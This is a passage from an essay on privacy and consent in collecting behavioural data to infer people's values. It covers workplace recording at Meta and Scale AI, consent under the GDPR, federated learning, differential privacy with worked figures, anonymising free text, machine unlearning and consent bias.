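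Meta employees could not opt out of the recording programme at first. More than 1,800 signed a petition against it, and some feared that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026). Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or, according to Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026), request an exemption. It suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. Meta has said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

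The stated aim of the recordings was to teach software to use menus and keyboard shortcuts, but a recording of someone's screen can also be used to infer their values. A promise about purpose gives little protection once the whole company can access the data. Pausing the recording doesn't fully protect people either, because gaps in the log can reveal when they had something to hide.

Noyb filed five complaints in October 2026 against Scale AI, whose Outlier platform pays freelancers to produce training data. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, some of which recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Four workers had asked for copies of their data and, according to the complaints, received no answer. Scale AI called the claims unfounded. In The Straits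 Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says that workers consent to its practices and opt in to a separate tool that records their screens. Regulators have not ruled on the complaints.

That screen tool takes a screenshot about once a minute on some projects. According to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je*, Outlier warns in its terms that the screenshots may include private messages and information about other people. A friend whose message is captured this way has not consented to it.

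### Where consent breaks down

Employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, so the European Data Protection Board regards consent as a problematic basis for processing employees' data. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor cited by Artvoice, thinks the GDPR would probably treat recording like Meta's as a violation. Making the recording optional would help, but if only a few people in a team refuse, their manager may be able to identify them. A better test of consent is whether an employee can refuse without anyone who decides on her pay or promotion finding out.

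Visitors to a home with sensors usually haven't been asked whether they agree to be recorded. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so the woman may look at her own log without her guest's permission. That exemption does not cover the company that receives the log. The company could offer a guest mode that stops the recording, but the analyst would then lose data from the evenings when guests change how she behaves, and the gaps would show how often she has visitors.

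When an online service offered directly to children relies on consent, a parent must give it for a child under 16, though member states may lower the age to 13. The child can still lose privacy even when a parent has consented. For example, a 12-year-old might tell a device why she stays in her room, and the parent who gave consent may want to hear the answer. Her values are also still forming, so there is a good case for regularly deleting any profile of them rather than keeping it into her adulthood.

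The remaining case is a woman who agreed to logging but not to value inference. Suppose she accepted a request to "record your heating to help you save energy". Estimating how much cold she will tolerate arguably serves that purpose, but estimating how much she cares about the climate so that a political party can write to her clearly does not. A separate request for permission to infer her values would be better, but she still couldn't foresee what she was agreeing to, because she doesn't know what can be inferred from her log. The collector could show her the result privately and ask again before anyone else sees it. This would interrupt her again, but it is probably worth doing for a sensitive inference.

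### Keeping the data at home

The simplest technical protection is to do the inference on a device in the home. The thermostat's hub could estimate the woman's values, choose a tariff and send the supplier only the choice, not the log. However, a small device can't run the largest language models, researchers can't check its estimates, and anyone in the house who can open it can read the profile. The supplier can still infer something about her from the tariff.

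The hub would still need a prior based on other households. Federated learning can supply one without collecting their logs. A server sends every hub the same model, each hub adjusts it to fit its own data, and the server averages the adjustments and repeats the process. But in 2019 Zhu, Liu and Han showed that an attacker could sometimes reconstruct training images and text almost exactly from such adjustments. Cryptography can hide each household's adjustment so that the server sees only the total, but this requires more computation and makes it harder to detect a device that sends faulty or falsified adjustments.

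### Differential privacy and rare values

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a published result about whether a particular person was in the data. A randomised procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person and any set of results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives more protection. With ε = 0.1, including the woman can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely as it would have been without her.

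Suppose 1,000 people each name the value that matters most when they set their heating. Thrift gets 580 answers, comfort 300, climate 116 and religious duty 4. A standard way to protect the respondents' privacy is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε to each count.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one person can multiply the probability of a result | 1.11 | 2.72 |
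| Average error in each count | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that the count for religious duty falls below zero | 34% | 1% |

An error of 10 hardly matters for thrift, but it completely hides religious duty. A council that relied on the noisy counts could easily conclude that nobody holds that value. With 100,000 people and the same proportions, religious duty would have about 400 answers, and an average error of 10 would matter little. The noise therefore mainly harms results for small studies and small minorities, and members of small minorities often have the most to fear from exposure.

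The method is also poorly suited to estimating one person's values, because its purpose is to limit what a result reveals about any individual. The woman's phone could add noise to her answer before sending it. With two possible answers and ε = 1, it would send her actual answer 73% of the time and the other one otherwise. In the earlier calculation, "for the climate" raised the probability of the climate motive from 0.5 to 0.75. With this noise, the same answer would raise it only to about 0.63. Asking her again would recover some of the lost information, but each new answer would weaken her protection, because the values of ε add up.

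Differential privacy also does not prevent inferences about people outside the data. If a study shows that a certain heating pattern usually means religious observance, anyone who has the woman's log can apply the finding to her, whether or not she took part.

### Why free text is hard to anonymise

Deleting names from a stated reason often leaves enough to identify the speaker. "I keep it cold since the bakery closed and my husband's trial drug made him feverish" contains no name, but a neighbour would recognise the couple. The combination of details identifies them, so no list of forbidden words will catch it. OPeRA masks personal data, which could remove an address but not a distinctive story like this one.

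Language models have made the problem worse. In 2023 Staab and colleagues gave models Reddit comments and asked them to guess the writers' personal attributes, such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and later models are probably better.

Replacing a person's stated reason with a category such as "thrift" is much safer than keeping their words, but it loses anything the category doesn't cover, such as a dread of debt. Tzeng and colleagues designed software agents that decide which parts of a reason to withhold. An agent drops a private fact unless it bears on a value that the speaker or the listener holds. In their simulation of a pandemic, these agents revealed less and resolved more conflicts than agents that shared everything. But an explanation tailored to the listener is poorer evidence of why the speaker acted. If Bella has a private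 reason for not wearing a mask but mentions only that the office is safe, an analyst will wrongly predict that she would wear one if it weren't.

### Withdrawal after training

If the woman withdraws her consent, the supplier can stop recording, and it will usually have to delete her log and her answers. It should also delete the inferred profile, since a label like "thrifty, worried about debt" may be more sensitive than the readings it was inferred from.

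Her data are harder to remove from a model trained on thousands of households, because they have slightly changed many of its numbers and no single part of it is hers. Retraining the model without her data is certain to work, but it takes a lot of computing if people withdraw every week. The supplier can reduce this work by dividing the households into, say, 20 groups, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions. A withdrawal then affects one group, and the supplier repeats about a twentieth of the work. But each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data, so it learns less about rare values. Methods that need less computing try to adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on her data, though it is difficult to verify that they have worked.

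In 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. What a developer should do when someone withdraws consent may depend on what can be extracted from the model. If a language model can reproduce a woman's sentence about her husband's illness, deleting the original file has not removed it. If the developer trained the model with strong differential privacy, the model would be almost the same without her data, so there is less reason to retrain it. Whoever collects the data should tell people before they agree whether withdrawing would lead to retraining or only to deletion of the original file.

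### Who agrees to take part

People who consent to recording differ from those who refuse. Tu and colleagues (2004) found an extreme case in a Canadian register of stroke patients that required consent. Of the patients who joined the register, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who didn't join, largely because the sickest patients couldn't consent. Kho and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 studies of medical records and found differences between people who consented and people who didn't, but the differences had no consistent direction, so researchers can't apply a standard correction.

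The bias from studying only people who consent is worse for value inference because privacy is itself a value. Keusch and colleagues (2019) asked members of a German online panel whether they would let researchers collect data from their smartphones, and those with greater privacy concerns were less willing. Suppose half of all households rank privacy above thrift, and 20% of those households agree to share their logs, compared with 60% of the rest. Only a quarter of the sample would then rank privacy above thrift.

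Adjusting the sample to match the population's age and income won't correct for the absence of people who refused to share their data, unless those traits predict concern about privacy. Even in Kalimeri and colleagues' representative sample, everyone had agreed to share their browsing or phone data. Researchers also can't weight people by how much they value privacy, because they don't know how the people who refused would have answered.

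Silence is not valid consent under the GDPR, so researchers cannot rely on it to record everyone who fails to object, even though this would produce a more representative sample. It is better to offer several levels of participation. People who refuse a sensor in their home may still answer three anonymous questions about their values, and their answers would give researchers an idea of how much the people who accepted the sensor differ from everyone else.
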